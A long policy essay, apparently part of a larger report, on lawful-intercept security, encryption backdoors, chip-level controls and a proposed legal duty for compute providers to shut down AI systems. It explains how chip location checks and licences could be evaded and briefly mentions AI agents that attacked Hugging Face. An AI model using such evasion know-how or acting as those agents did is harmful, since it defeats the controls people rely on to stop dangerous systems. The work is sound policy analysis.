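On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on one of its networks. Bloomberg Law's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the bureau uses the network to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. The affected system was unclassified and stored data from pen registers, which record the numbers a phone calls, and trap-and-trace devices, which record the numbers that call it.

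Two people familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that the breach had exposed targets' phone numbers. The data did not include the content of calls, and a phone number does not always identify its user. A foreign intelligence service could still compare the numbers with those of its own agents. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official, told the outlet that a service could learn from such data which contacts to drop.

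The FBI confirmed that the intruders had gained access through a third party and that the breach was a "major incident" under the federal information security law, which required it to notify Congress. According to a memo described by CPO Magazine, the intruders had used the infrastructure of a commercial internet provider's vendor. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected Chinese connection, but Nextgov/FCW could not confirm it, and CPO Magazine found no established link to Salt Typhoon. The reports do not say how long the intruders had access.

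This breach happened at the receiving end of the surveillance system. The reports do not suggest that the intruders started any taps, which CALEA leaves to carriers' employees. That rule does not protect information that carriers have already delivered. When an agency collects data from many companies, an intruder can also find in one place what would otherwise be spread across them.

### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

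Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, responded to Salt Typhoon in December 2024 with a draft ruling on carriers' security. "We do not have the luxury of waiting," she said (Telecompetitor, 2024). The commission adopted the ruling on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, and it took effect at once.

Section 105 of CALEA requires carriers to ensure that interceptions on their switching premises happen only with legal authority and an employee's intervention. The FCC reasoned that a carrier cannot ensure this if hackers can intercept calls, and that the section therefore also requires carriers to secure their networks against outsiders. EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) notes that the duty covered how carriers manage their networks as well as the equipment they choose.

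The ruling listed basic precautions that a carrier would probably have to take to comply, such as changing default passwords, requiring more than a password to log in, limiting each employee's access to what their role requires and patching known flaws. Carriers would have had to apply them across the whole company, because an attacker who enters through an office computer or a supplier can move through the network to a well-protected switch. The FCC also proposed detailed rules that would have required written security plans from a much wider group, including broadcasters and satellite companies.

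Brendan Carr, a commissioner who dissented from the ruling, became chairman days later. Three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and EPIC, a privacy group, opposed the request. On 20 November 2025 the commission rescinded the ruling by two votes to one and dropped the proposed rules (FCC, 2025). In the adopted order, it found its earlier interpretation "legally erroneous and ineffective", according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025).

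The draft of the order gave three legal objections:

- the FCC can enforce CALEA only through rules, and it had announced this duty without making any;
- section 105 covers interceptions within a carrier's "switching premises", and the ruling had applied it to the entire network;
- courts generally treat "interception" as capturing a communication while it is in transit, so the section does not cover stored data.

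The FCC's practical objection was that the duty was vague, applied equally to every carrier regardless of size or risk, and gave carriers no guidance on which flaws to fix first. The commission preferred voluntary cooperation and noted that carriers had agreed to patch equipment faster, review who had access, search more actively for intruders and share information about threats.

Commissioner Anna Gomez voted against the rescission, arguing in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the words "ensure" and "only" in section 105 create a duty to secure networks. She wrote that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop hackers working for a foreign state, and that after the next breach there would be no standard for judging what a carrier should have done. The majority had listed cybersecurity rules that carriers already face under securities and state law,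 but she replied that none of these had addressed the weaknesses that Salt Typhoon used. Cantwell objected that the FCC was relying on the cooperation of carriers that had failed to detect the hackers and had not shown her that they had removed them.

The majority has the stronger reading of section 105, whose text concerns wiretaps at the switch and does not mention passwords on office computers. But under that reading, the section does not protect a stored list of surveillance targets, one of the most damaging things an intruder could take. The majority's preference for cooperation is harder to defend. According to the draft, the proper way to apply CALEA was to propose rules and invite public comment, yet in the same document the FCC withdrew the proposal that would have begun that process. Gomez had offered to work on a bipartisan version, and the majority declined.

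### Mandating a capability without a duty to protect it

Congress gave CALEA's wiretap requirements deadlines, money and a process for settling technical standards, but the law's security provisions are much thinner. Besides section 105, the law requires a carrier's intercept capability to protect information about the government's surveillance. But a carrier that follows the published industry standard counts as compliant with that requirement, and the standard Landau examined did not require users to prove their identity. A carrier could therefore have met its legal obligations with a poorly protected intercept system. Thirty years after the law passed, the FCC tried to create a general security duty, but the attempt lasted ten months.

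A legal duty would probably have helped most against ordinary neglect. The precautions in the January ruling address the kinds of basic weakness that the FBI blamed for Salt Typhoon, and carriers could have adopted them years earlier at modest cost compared with what they had spent on wiretap software. Without that duty, they had little commercial reason to protect information that mattered more to the government than to their customers.

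But a duty to secure these systems would not have been enough on its own. Greek rules already required phone companies to have policies for keeping communications confidential, and the regulator's €76 million fine came after the tapping was over. The FBI was subject to federal information security law when intruders entered its network through a third party. In Athens, nobody checked whether the safeguards worked until text messages stopped arriving. The NSA's tests of American switches suggest that inspecting equipment before it goes into service finds problems that a written duty alone does not fix.

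The shutdown proposals differ on whether companies would have to secure the capability. The British clause would have been added to a general cyber security Bill, so the law requiring data centre operators to install shutdown equipment would also have required them to protect it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to have a shutdown capability, but CISA's technical standards for using it would be voluntary. Unless the Secretary of Homeland Security wrote security requirements into the binding rule, the bill would repeat CALEA's imbalance.

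## What did disputes over built-in access to encryption and chips establish?

CALEA never required phone companies to decrypt messages that customers had encrypted themselves. Since 1993, American and British officials have tried several times to close that gap with exceptional access, a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data. Most computer security researchers have opposed these attempts. Since 2025, lawmakers and chip makers have had a similar argument about controls built into AI chips.

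The case for exceptional access holds only if the authorities have a lawful need to read some encrypted data, engineers can keep a key that only the authorities can use, and the added risk is acceptable.

### How much do investigators need it?

Opponents of built-in access seldom deny the need for lawful surveillance outright. In *Keys under doormats* (2015), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues do not object to lawful surveillance orders, but they argue that officials have exaggerated how much encryption hinders them. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible. According to Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), investigators encountered encryption on only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it never kept them from getting the evidence.

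Those figures are out of date, since by 2025 encryption was defeating investigators on more than a quarter of wiretaps. Blaze's other argument has held up better. He pointed out that a readable copy of the data, or the key to it, is usually on some computer that police can search or hack. Two technical directors at the British intelligence agency GCHQ replied in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (Levy and Robinson, 2018) that hacking requires governments to stockpile software flaws, while the public expects them to report flaws so that companies can fix them.

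### A key for the authorities alone: the Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary phone calls. Worried that criminals would use it, the US government persuaded the company to replace its encryption with a chip designed by the NSA. The government announced this Clipper chip in April 1993. It used key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of a key in case the authorities need it:

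1. The two phones agreed on a session key, a secret number used for that call only.
2. Each chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its own permanent "unit key". It packed this copy into a 128-bit field along with its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors or tampering.
3. The chip encrypted the whole field with a key common to all such chips and sent it at the start of the call. The chip at the other end would not decrypt the call until it had received a valid field.
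4. Police with a wiretap order recorded the call, decrypted the field and took the serial number to two escrow agencies, each of which held half of the unit key.
5. With both halves, police could recover the session key and listen to the call.

Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, tested a related device that the NSA gave him. He found that the receiving chip used the checksum to judge whether a field was valid. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 values, so a computer could try random fields until the chip accepted one, typically after tens of thousands of attempts. The caller would then have strong encryption, and the police could not use the field.

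The flaw let users escape the government's access, but it did not let eavesdroppers hear anybody's calls. The government replied in a statement published by NIST, the US standards agency, that its researchers had known of the weakness and accepted it because exploiting it would take a user substantial time and trouble. That is a fair answer for ordinary customers, but it is less reassuring about organised criminals, who could have paid one programmer to do the work for all of them.

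Blaze himself doubts that the flaw caused Clipper to fail. He blames the difficulty of protecting a growing database of keys, and the cost of special hardware at a time when software could encrypt almost for free. Only AT&T made a full product with the chip. The product sold for over $1,000, and the government had to promise to buy a large number. Clipper was effectively dead by 1996, and by 2000 the government had given up on its successors too. Thieves never had the chance to break into a large escrow database, so Clipper is better evidence about evasion and cost than about break-ins.

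### The objections in *Keys Under Doormats*

Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze and Landau, returned to the subject in 2015, when the FBI's director and the British prime minister were again asking for access. Abelson and colleagues make several objections, which do not all rest on the same grounds.

One problem is that exceptional access conflicts with forward secrecy, which many services now use. These services make a new key for each exchange and then delete it, so an intruder who steals a server's long-term key still can't read old messages. Exceptional access would require somebody to keep a key that opens those messages, so one theft could expose years of them. Modern services also often use the same temporary key to encrypt a message and to prove who sent it. Anyone given that key could forge messages as well as read them.

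"Keys Under Doormats" also objects that exceptional access would make systems more complex, and every added feature can interact with others in ways that create flaws. Phone companies use fairly similar equipment, whereas exceptional access would involve hundreds of thousands of software developers. Investigators would normally use it in secret, which would make it harder to test. If it were built into hardware, flaws found after sale would be expensive and often infeasible to fix.

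Exceptional access would also create a concentrated target for attackers. Anyone who stole the authorities' credentials would have the same access. Security engineers normally protect such credentials by keeping them offline or splitting them among several people, but both precautions would be impractical because police want access quickly.

"Keys Under Doormats" argues that the greatest obstacle to built-in access may be that many governments would demand it. A phone maker would have to recognise genuine requests from thousands of police agencies around the world. It is also unclear whether a British company whose messaging app has users in China would have to give access to the Chinese police.

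The evidence for these objections was indirect, since nobody had run exceptional access on the scale that officials wanted. It came largely from lawful intercept, including the Athens taps and the NSA's tests of American switches. The Salt Typhoon intrusions, made public nine years later, strengthened the argument about targets.

### Is any system free of risk?

Abelson and colleagues asked officials for a concrete proposal, and Levy and Robinson outlined one in 2018. They agreed that a global key held by governments would be "catastrophically dumb" and proposed instead that a messaging company add an investigator to a suspect's chat or call. The messages would stay end-to-end encrypted, but the investigator could decrypt them too. The company would have to stop the suspect's phone from showing that somebody had joined.

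Levy and Robinson mainly argued that security is a matter of degree. Users already rely on a messaging company to write good code, protect its networks and connect them to the right person, so the company could already betray them. On this view, exceptional access is acceptable if it does not fundamentally change how much users must trust the company and does not make abuse easier. Levy and Robinson also wanted a company employee involved in every request, outside experts to review the design, and some form of public audit.

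In its *Encryption Policy Key Takeaways*, a working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment rejected as straw men the ideas that all work on access should stop and that police cannot protect the public without access to everything. It wanted people to judge each proposal separately.

The outline did not persuade most critics. Schneier (2019), in *Evaluating the GCHQ Exceptional Access Proposal*, wrote that nearly all technologists in the field think adding eavesdropping features makes systems less secure. In May 2019, civil society groups, researchers and companies argued in an open letter that the proposal threatened cybersecurity and human rights (Privacy International, *Ghosts in Your Machine*, 2019).

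Levy and Robinson are right that no real system is perfectly secure, so showing that a proposal adds some risk can't settle the question. But their proposal has trouble passing their own test. A messaging app's list of participants shows users who can read their messages, and the company would have to build a way to falsify that list. An intruder who took over the company's identity system could then falsify it too. Their test is still useful for judging other built-in capabilities, including shutdown.

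### Britain's demand to Apple

Apple normally holds the keys to most data in iCloud, its online storage service, so it can give police readable copies. An optional setting called Advanced Data Protection leaves the keys to backups, photos and most other data on the customer's devices, where Apple can't use them. In early 2025 the Home Secretary gave Apple a "technical capability notice" concerning this setting.

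Such a notice obliges a company to develop and maintain the ability to help once officials have a warrant, just as a shutdown duty would oblige a provider to be ready for an order. The notice does not itself authorise surveillance, as Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape*. The company can ask for a review and then appeal, but may not reveal that the notice exists without the Home Secretary's permission.

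In February 2025 Apple withdrew the setting from British users and then challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases. The order covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to a court filing cited in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The US government objected, and in August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the order. Within weeks the Financial Times reported a new one, which covered only users in Britain, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026). Apple's first claim lapsed, and it began a second in July 2026.

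The government had refused to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that one did, finding that official confirmation would tell adversaries nothing they could not learn elsewhere. It did not publish the notice's contents or decide whether the notice was lawful. The parties expect to agree on a timetable for a full hearing in the first half of 2027 (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026). A government spokesperson said the notice only requires Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026).

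On 21 November new users in Britain still could not turn on the setting, and *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) adds that existing users will eventually have to turn it off. The government has probably gained some of the access it wanted, because Apple can read the backups of people who never used the setting. But millions of law-abiding customers have lost the option of stronger protection, and a careful criminal can store files with another service.

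The dispute also supports the warning about many governments, even when those governments are close allies. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that, according to Apple, Britain had allowed the company to brief the vice-president and the attorney general but not to discuss the matter in further detail with Congress.

### What controls inside a chip could do

A shutdown duty on compute providers can't reach a company that owns its machines, or chips smuggled abroad. Controls built into the chips could, in principle, reach both. The main proposals are location checks, remote disabling and licences that expire.

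Location checks use the speed of light to show that a chip is within a certain distance of a server. The server, at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. If smugglers took chips sold to a customer in Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the chips would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Delaying the reply would only make the chips seem farther away. However, the smugglers could extract a chip's secret key and answer from another machine in Singapore, or disconnect the chips and never reply.

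With **expiring licences**, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid licence, a small file signed by a regulator or manufacturer. Each licence covers one chip for a set amount of time or computation. The chip checks the signature, counts down the allowance and then slows or stops until it receives another licence. A one-time code prevents the owner from reusing an old file. The chip does not need an internet connection, because somebody can deliver the file on a memory stick.

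**Remote disabling** is the closest to what people usually mean by a kill switch. The chip stops when it receives a signed command. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that hardware could shut down a large cluster automatically if it exceeded a set threshold.

These controls would behave very differently in an emergency or after a theft:

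| Control | Time needed to stop a chip | What a thief could do with the secret key |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Does not stop it | Make one smuggled chip appear to be in the right place |
| Expiring licence | Up to the time left on the licence | Issue licences to any chip, defeating the control |
| Remote disabling | Seconds, if the chip is connected | Switch off every chip that obeys the key |

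Shorter licences stop chips sooner but make them more vulnerable to outages at the licensing office. If licences last 30 days and renewal dates are spread evenly, refusing to renew them takes an average of 15 days to stop a chip. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed less than five days. One-hour licences would cut the average to 30 minutes, but an outage of more than an hour would stop every chip that depended on the office. Licences are therefore better suited to enforcing rules that don't need a fast response, such as a limit on training, than to halting a runaway agent.

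Al Ramiah and colleagues want these mechanisms mainly for that slower purpose. They propose a worldwide "pause button" that would combine chip controls, export rules and a register of chips to prevent training runs above an agreed amount of computation. They argue that hardware limits would make violations difficult as well as illegal, so regulators would not have to depend on the goodwill of companies or governments. But they acknowledge that the hardware changes in particular are not ready. A limit on very large training runs would do little to stop someone from running a stolen model. Chips already in use would need new software or replacement, and CALEA's slow progress suggests that replacement could take years.

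### Nvidia between Washington and Beijing

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and no public evidence has contradicted the denial. China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, so the summons is weak evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. But it suggests that the prospect alone of an American off switch can drive away a chip maker's foreign customers.

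Five days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post rejecting backdoors and kill switches in chips. He argued that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw outside the owner's control and a gift to hackers, unlike the feature for erasing a lost phone, which the owner chooses to use. He also cited Clipper, but the flaw Blaze found there helped users evade the government rather than helping outsiders break in. Clipper is a better comparison for the worry about a database of keys.

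Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, and its objections may not extend to location checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of a bill that would require the checks, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do them. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

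### What the Chip Security Act would require

Foster's bill is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Ted Lieu, who later co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, is also a sponsor, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. As introduced, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* explains that chip makers would have to report suspected diversion and that the department would study further methods.

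Chip location can be verified without adding a new feature to the chip. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would also accept periodic on-site audits or, under certain conditions, certificates from an American company that it still has all its chips. These alternatives weaken the objection of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which warns that mandatory location features would create new vulnerabilities in the chips. That warning applies to the timed replies but hardly to on-site audits.

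The bill does not require a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, describes it as explicitly forbidding one. But the clause it quotes only bars interpreting the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (a lock that stops a chip outside a permitted area). A manufacturer could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and Congress could still require one in another law. The export requirement would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

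The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, Legis1 reports. On 3 December 2026, the last Senate committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chip Security Act is very probably one of them, because it was among three candidates in November and *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) quotes Senator Jim Banks as saying that the package includes export-control legislation from Cotton. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill when Banks spoke.

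### Which objections apply to shutdown?

Some objections to exceptional access depend on the secrecy of data, and most of these do not apply to a shutdown duty. A provider can stop a customer's machines without the customer's encryption keys, so the duty is compatible with forward secrecy. Somebody who steals a shutdown credential can do great harm with it, but cannot use it to read years of past messages. A shutdown capability also does not have to work unnoticed. Providers can rehearse with it openly, and customers will usually know within minutes if somebody has misused it, whereas the Athens taps went unnoticed for months. A legislature could lose part of this advantage by making shutdown notices as secret as the one Apple received.

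Complexity matters for shutdown too, but much more for chips than for cloud services, and Levy and Robinson's test helps explain why. Cloud customers already trust their provider to keep their machines running, and the provider can already stop those machines. Only the channel for shutdown orders would be new, though it would still need careful engineering. A company that buys chips outright does not depend on the manufacturer in that way. Remote disabling would give the manufacturer or a government a new and lasting power over equipment it had already sold, and a flaw in the hardware might be impossible to repair.

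The objection about concentrated targets is at least as strong for a shutdown capability. Clipper's designers could split each key between two agencies because police had time to wait for both. A shutdown order may have to work within minutes, which adds to the pressure to keep a powerful credential online and in few hands. A thief could do far less damage with a credential that stops a single customer than with one that works on every chip of a certain model.

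Conflicts between governments would also remain. A law that let one named official give orders to a country's providers would avoid the problem of recognising thousands of police agencies, but it would not help a provider that receives contradictory orders from several countries. The conflict is sharper with chips. If the United States could disable exported chips, including those in other countries' hospitals, banks and armies, those countries' governments would have good reason to demand the same power or buy chips elsewhere.

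## Is a mechanism that stops systems safer than one that listens to them?

An intruder who takes over a wiretap function learns secrets, while one who takes over a shutdown capability can cause an outage. The outage is in some ways less harmful, because staff can usually restart the machines but nobody can make leaked information secret again.

A stopping mechanism has other dangers, though. One person could use it against thousands of customers at once and choose the worst moment to do so. It might also sit unused for years while its software and the staff's knowledge go out of date. No compute provider has yet worked under a shutdown duty, so the evidence comes from other equipment that can be switched off remotely and from two large accidents.

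### How quickly people notice, and what they can undo

Customers would notice a shutdown at once, but not the theft of the credentials used to trigger it, which an intruder could hold for years before using. Written evidence to Parliament from the Cabinet Office describes Chinese state-sponsored hackers who avoided detection by using American infrastructure operators' own administration tools, and warns that such hackers want to stay inside these networks as well as break in. Partial misuse would also be hard to spot. If an intruder slowed a training run by 5%, the developer would probably suspect a faulty chip.

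Fast detection also helps less when one command reaches everything. In March 2026 an attacker took over an administrator account at Stryker, an American medical equipment maker, and used the "wipe" command in Microsoft Intune, a tool companies use to manage staff phones and computers. According to an unnamed source cited in Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, this erased nearly 80,000 devices in three hours.

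Companies choose to have a command that wipes lost or stolen devices, just as phone owners choose to have the erasing feature that Nvidia's security chief defended, but an intruder still used the wipe command. In an alert, CISA (2026) then urged companies to require a second administrator to approve any device wipe.

Stopping a cloud customer's machines is easier to undo than wiping them, because the data normally stays on disk, but the consequences outside the data centre may be permanent. *U.S. Agencies Warn Refrigeration Controller Attacks Could Cause Fires and Inventory Losses* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how hackers altered refrigeration controllers at hundreds of European supermarkets to spoil food. A shop can turn its freezers back on, but it still has to throw the food away. Similarly, restoring a hospital's computers doesn't undo the hours it spent treating patients without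 them.

### Off switches in meters, buses and solar panels

In 2010 Britain planned to replace its 47 million energy meters with smart meters that suppliers could turn off remotely. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, computer scientists at Cambridge, warned that an enemy might use the same function to turn off the country's lights. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), the blog post announcing their paper, explains that energy companies wanted the function so they could move customers who did not pay to prepayment tariffs without going to court. The Register (2010) reported that Anderson called the result a "strategic vulnerability".

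The companies wanted the switch for debt collection, but it put the whole country at risk, because a supplier that could disconnect one household for non-payment could also disconnect millions.

Suppliers had already installed about two million smart meters by the time GCHQ stepped in. IBTimes UK's *GCHQ steps in to combat hackers attempting to crash UK power grid* reports that the meters' communications relied on a single encryption key, so the theft of that key could have endangered the power grid. GCHQ developed further protections. DCC, the company that runs the network, now describes it in *Britain's secure smart meter network* as a closed system that does not use the internet and has two layers of encryption. DCC staff watch around the clock for unusual activity among more than 40 million messages a day.

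Britain has had no publicly known mass disconnection through its meters. This could mean that the protections work, or that nobody capable has tried. Cloud companies could not copy the whole arrangement, because their customers need to reach the control systems over the internet, but they could keep the channel for shutdown orders on a separate network.

In other equipment, the off switch is a by-product of maintenance. Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county, tested two electric buses in 2025 inside a mountain that blocked outside signals. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could reach the battery and power controls of its bus through a mobile connection, for updates and diagnostics. "In theory", Yutong could therefore stop the bus. The other bus, which was Dutch, could not receive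 updates remotely.

Yutong denied this, saying that it sends updates only with the operator's approval and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not the controls, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. Ruter's account of the connection deserves more weight because Ruter could examine the bus, but it did not report stopping a bus remotely. The bus had only one connection to the outside world, so Ruter could fairly easily isolate the bus, or delay incoming updates and inspect them first. Ruter expects this to get harder as manufacturers connect more of a bus's systems to each other.

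Solar equipment shows how much control remote access can give one company. Inverters convert the output of solar panels into electricity the grid can use, and manufacturers often keep remote access to them. DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) quotes Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council, who says that all inverter companies have "something like a kill switch". He says more than 220 gigawatts of European solar capacity depends on Chinese hardware, and that control of about 10 gigawatts would be enough for major disruption. Experts quoted in a Reuters story that TechCentral carried in May 2025 say three or four gigawatts would be enough. Podewils represents European manufacturers who compete with the Chinese ones, but even by his higher estimate, an attacker would need to control less than 5% of the capacity that depends on Chinese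 hardware.

The Reuters story's main, more alarming claim was that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, which could let somebody get around the firewalls that electricity companies install. The claim came from two unnamed people, who would not name the manufacturers or give numbers. The US energy department said that such functions might not be intended maliciously. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo". His criticism is fair, but inverters would be a worry even without hidden devices, because ordinary maintenance access would be enough wherever an owner has no firewall, and many households presumably have none.

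DW found no known case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid. In May 2026 the European Commission barred spending the EU funds it manages on Chinese inverters, but left installed ones in place. Equipment is difficult to make safe once people have bought it, which is also the main difficulty with remote disabling in chips.

### What an accidental mass stop costs

On 19 July 2024 the cyber security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its security software. Within 90 minutes it had crashed millions of them, according to Semafor. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024) puts the total at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows devices.

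The second accident began on 19 October 2025 in northern Virginia, where AWS has its most heavily used group of data centres. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a hidden flaw that caused automated software to delete the network address of a database service that many other AWS services rely on.

| | CrowdStrike update, 2024 | AWS outage, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | 8.5 million Windows computers | A database service, then launches of new servers, in one region |
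| How long | Hours for most organisations, days for some | 14.5 hours, longer for some customers |
| How staff fixed it | By hand, at each computer | Remotely, partly without an established procedure |
| Estimated loss | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies; perhaps $15 billion worldwide | $500–650 million for US companies |

The first loss estimate, which excludes Microsoft, comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), and the AWS estimate comes from its *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025). Parametrix sells insurance against such outages, so it benefits if companies think they are expensive. The figures are also uncertain. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses from the AWS outage at between $38 million and $581 million.

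Financial losses are an incomplete measure of the CrowdStrike outage's effects. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, based on scans of their internet-facing systems before, during and after the failure. Of the 1,098 affected services, 239 directly involved patient care, including access to medical scans, health records and fetal monitoring. In the part of the study that scanned network addresses, 58% of disruptions ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than two days. Because the scans were done from outside the hospitals, they cannot show whether staff found workarounds or whether any patient was harmed.

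Neither accident closely matches a wrongful shutdown order. In the AWS outage, customers' servers that were already running stayed on, but a shutdown order would turn them off, so a wrongful order affecting the same number of customers would probably cost more. CrowdStrike's failure was unusually slow to repair because somebody had to go to each computer, whereas a cloud company could restart its customers' machines remotely.

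### Restarting, and keeping the mechanism in working order

Remote restarts can also fail. AWS engineers found the cause of the outage within an hour and restored the missing address in under three hours, but the disruption lasted almost 12 hours more. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with them and collapsed under the load when it tried to reconnect to them all. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, so engineers tried several measures before limiting incoming work and selectively restarting parts of the system.

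Customers also could not open support cases for nearly three hours, because a subsystem that checked accounts was blocking legitimate users. A customer whose machines a provider had stopped by mistake would depend on a similar support channel.

AWS knows its own systems better than any regulator could. A shutdown capability that staff used once in ten years would probably surprise them more often than the systems they operate every day. The American wiretap law left many phone switches with working software that nobody was trained to use, and the harm there was a missed wiretap. An untested shutdown could fail to stop a dangerous system, or stop the wrong machines and leave engineers unable to restart them. The British clause would have required shutdown exercises, but rehearsing the restart matters at least as much for the data centre's other users.

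### If providers can already stop anyone, what does a duty add?

Defenders of a shutdown duty have a good reply to most of this, which is that large cloud companies can already cut off any customer, so a legal duty to keep that capability adds little danger. An intruder who took control of a provider's administration systems could cause a mass outage today. The Stryker attacker needed only the tool that the company used for routine work.

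This is largely right about the software that stops the machines. But a mandate would add other things around it.

One risk is that attackers could forge shutdown orders. At present, someone who wants AWS to cut off a competitor has to steal credentials or deceive staff, who have a strong commercial reason to keep customers online. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a covered provider could face heavy daily fines for defying an order, so its staff would be inclined to comply before checking that the order was genuine. A convincing forgery would then be much more useful to an attacker.

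A mandate would also give people outside the provider authority to start a shutdown, so the system's security would depend on their computers, passwords and judgement. In 2026, intruders reached the FBI's own surveillance network through a third party. An attacker who compromised the one agency allowed to give orders might reach every provider in the country, whereas today the attacker would have to break into each one separately.

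The risk from **uniform design** depends more on how detailed the rules are. If every provider used the same software or the same kind of key, one flaw would affect all of them, as the single key in the British meters might have done. Parametrix found that software companies suffered less than most industries from the CrowdStrike failure because they mostly run their cloud servers on Linux. It also wrote of CrowdStrike's security software that "a protective measure was unconsciously a risk aggregator". A shutdown mechanism would also be a protective measure connected directly to a great many machines.

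A published law would tell attackers which companies have the mechanism and roughly what it can do. This probably adds the least risk for the big cloud companies, which spies and criminals already know are worth attacking. The mandate matters more for a data centre landlord. If the landlord met the duty by installing a remote power-off for the building, the mandate would create a mass off switch where none existed.

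After its outage, AWS said it would limit how much capacity one of its automated systems could remove when it detects failures, so that a mistake could not spread so far. A shutdown duty would instead encourage providers to remove a customer's capacity as fast as possible. These aims conflict if a fast command can reach a whole region, but not if it can reach only one customer.

A mandate could also make existing controls safer. Providers can already shut customers down, with little outside scrutiny of how they protect that power. A law that made them rehearse shutdowns, log each one and require two people to approve large ones would reduce the chance of an accidental or malicious outage, including outages unrelated to AI.

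### A break-even calculation

The trade-off comes down to simple arithmetic. A duty pays for itself if

*chance that it prevents a disaster × cost of the disaster* is greater than *chance that it causes a wrongful stop × cost of that stop*,

leaving aside what providers spend on equipment and staff. All the figures below are invented to show how the calculation works.

Suppose that in any year there is a 0.1% chance that the mechanism prevents a loss of $1 trillion. On average, that benefit is worth $1 billion a year. Suppose also that a wrongful stop would cost $20 billion. The result then depends on how likely such a stop is:

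| Yearly chance of a wrongful stop | Average cost per year | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $400 million | $600 million gain |
| 5% | $1 billion | Zero |
| 10% | $2 billion | $1 billion loss |

So with these figures, the duty is worthwhile only if wrongful stops happen less than once every 20 years on average. Nobody knows whether that is realistic, because no such duty has ever been in force.

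The 0.1% is even harder to estimate because it combines several guesses. These could be a 1% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster, a 50% chance that the system runs on a covered provider, a 40% chance that people find it in time, and a 50% chance that the provider would not have stopped it without the duty. If providers would nearly always act voluntarily, so that the last figure is 10%, the yearly benefit falls to $200 million. The duty then costs more than it saves even when the chance of a wrongful stop is 2%.

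The same correction applies to the cost, which should include only the wrongful stops that the duty itself makes possible. If three-quarters of the 2% came from intruders who could have used the provider's existing controls, the duty would be responsible for only 0.5%, or $100 million a year. The defenders' reply about existing controls therefore affects the calculation, but no one has measured what share of wrongful stops it covers.

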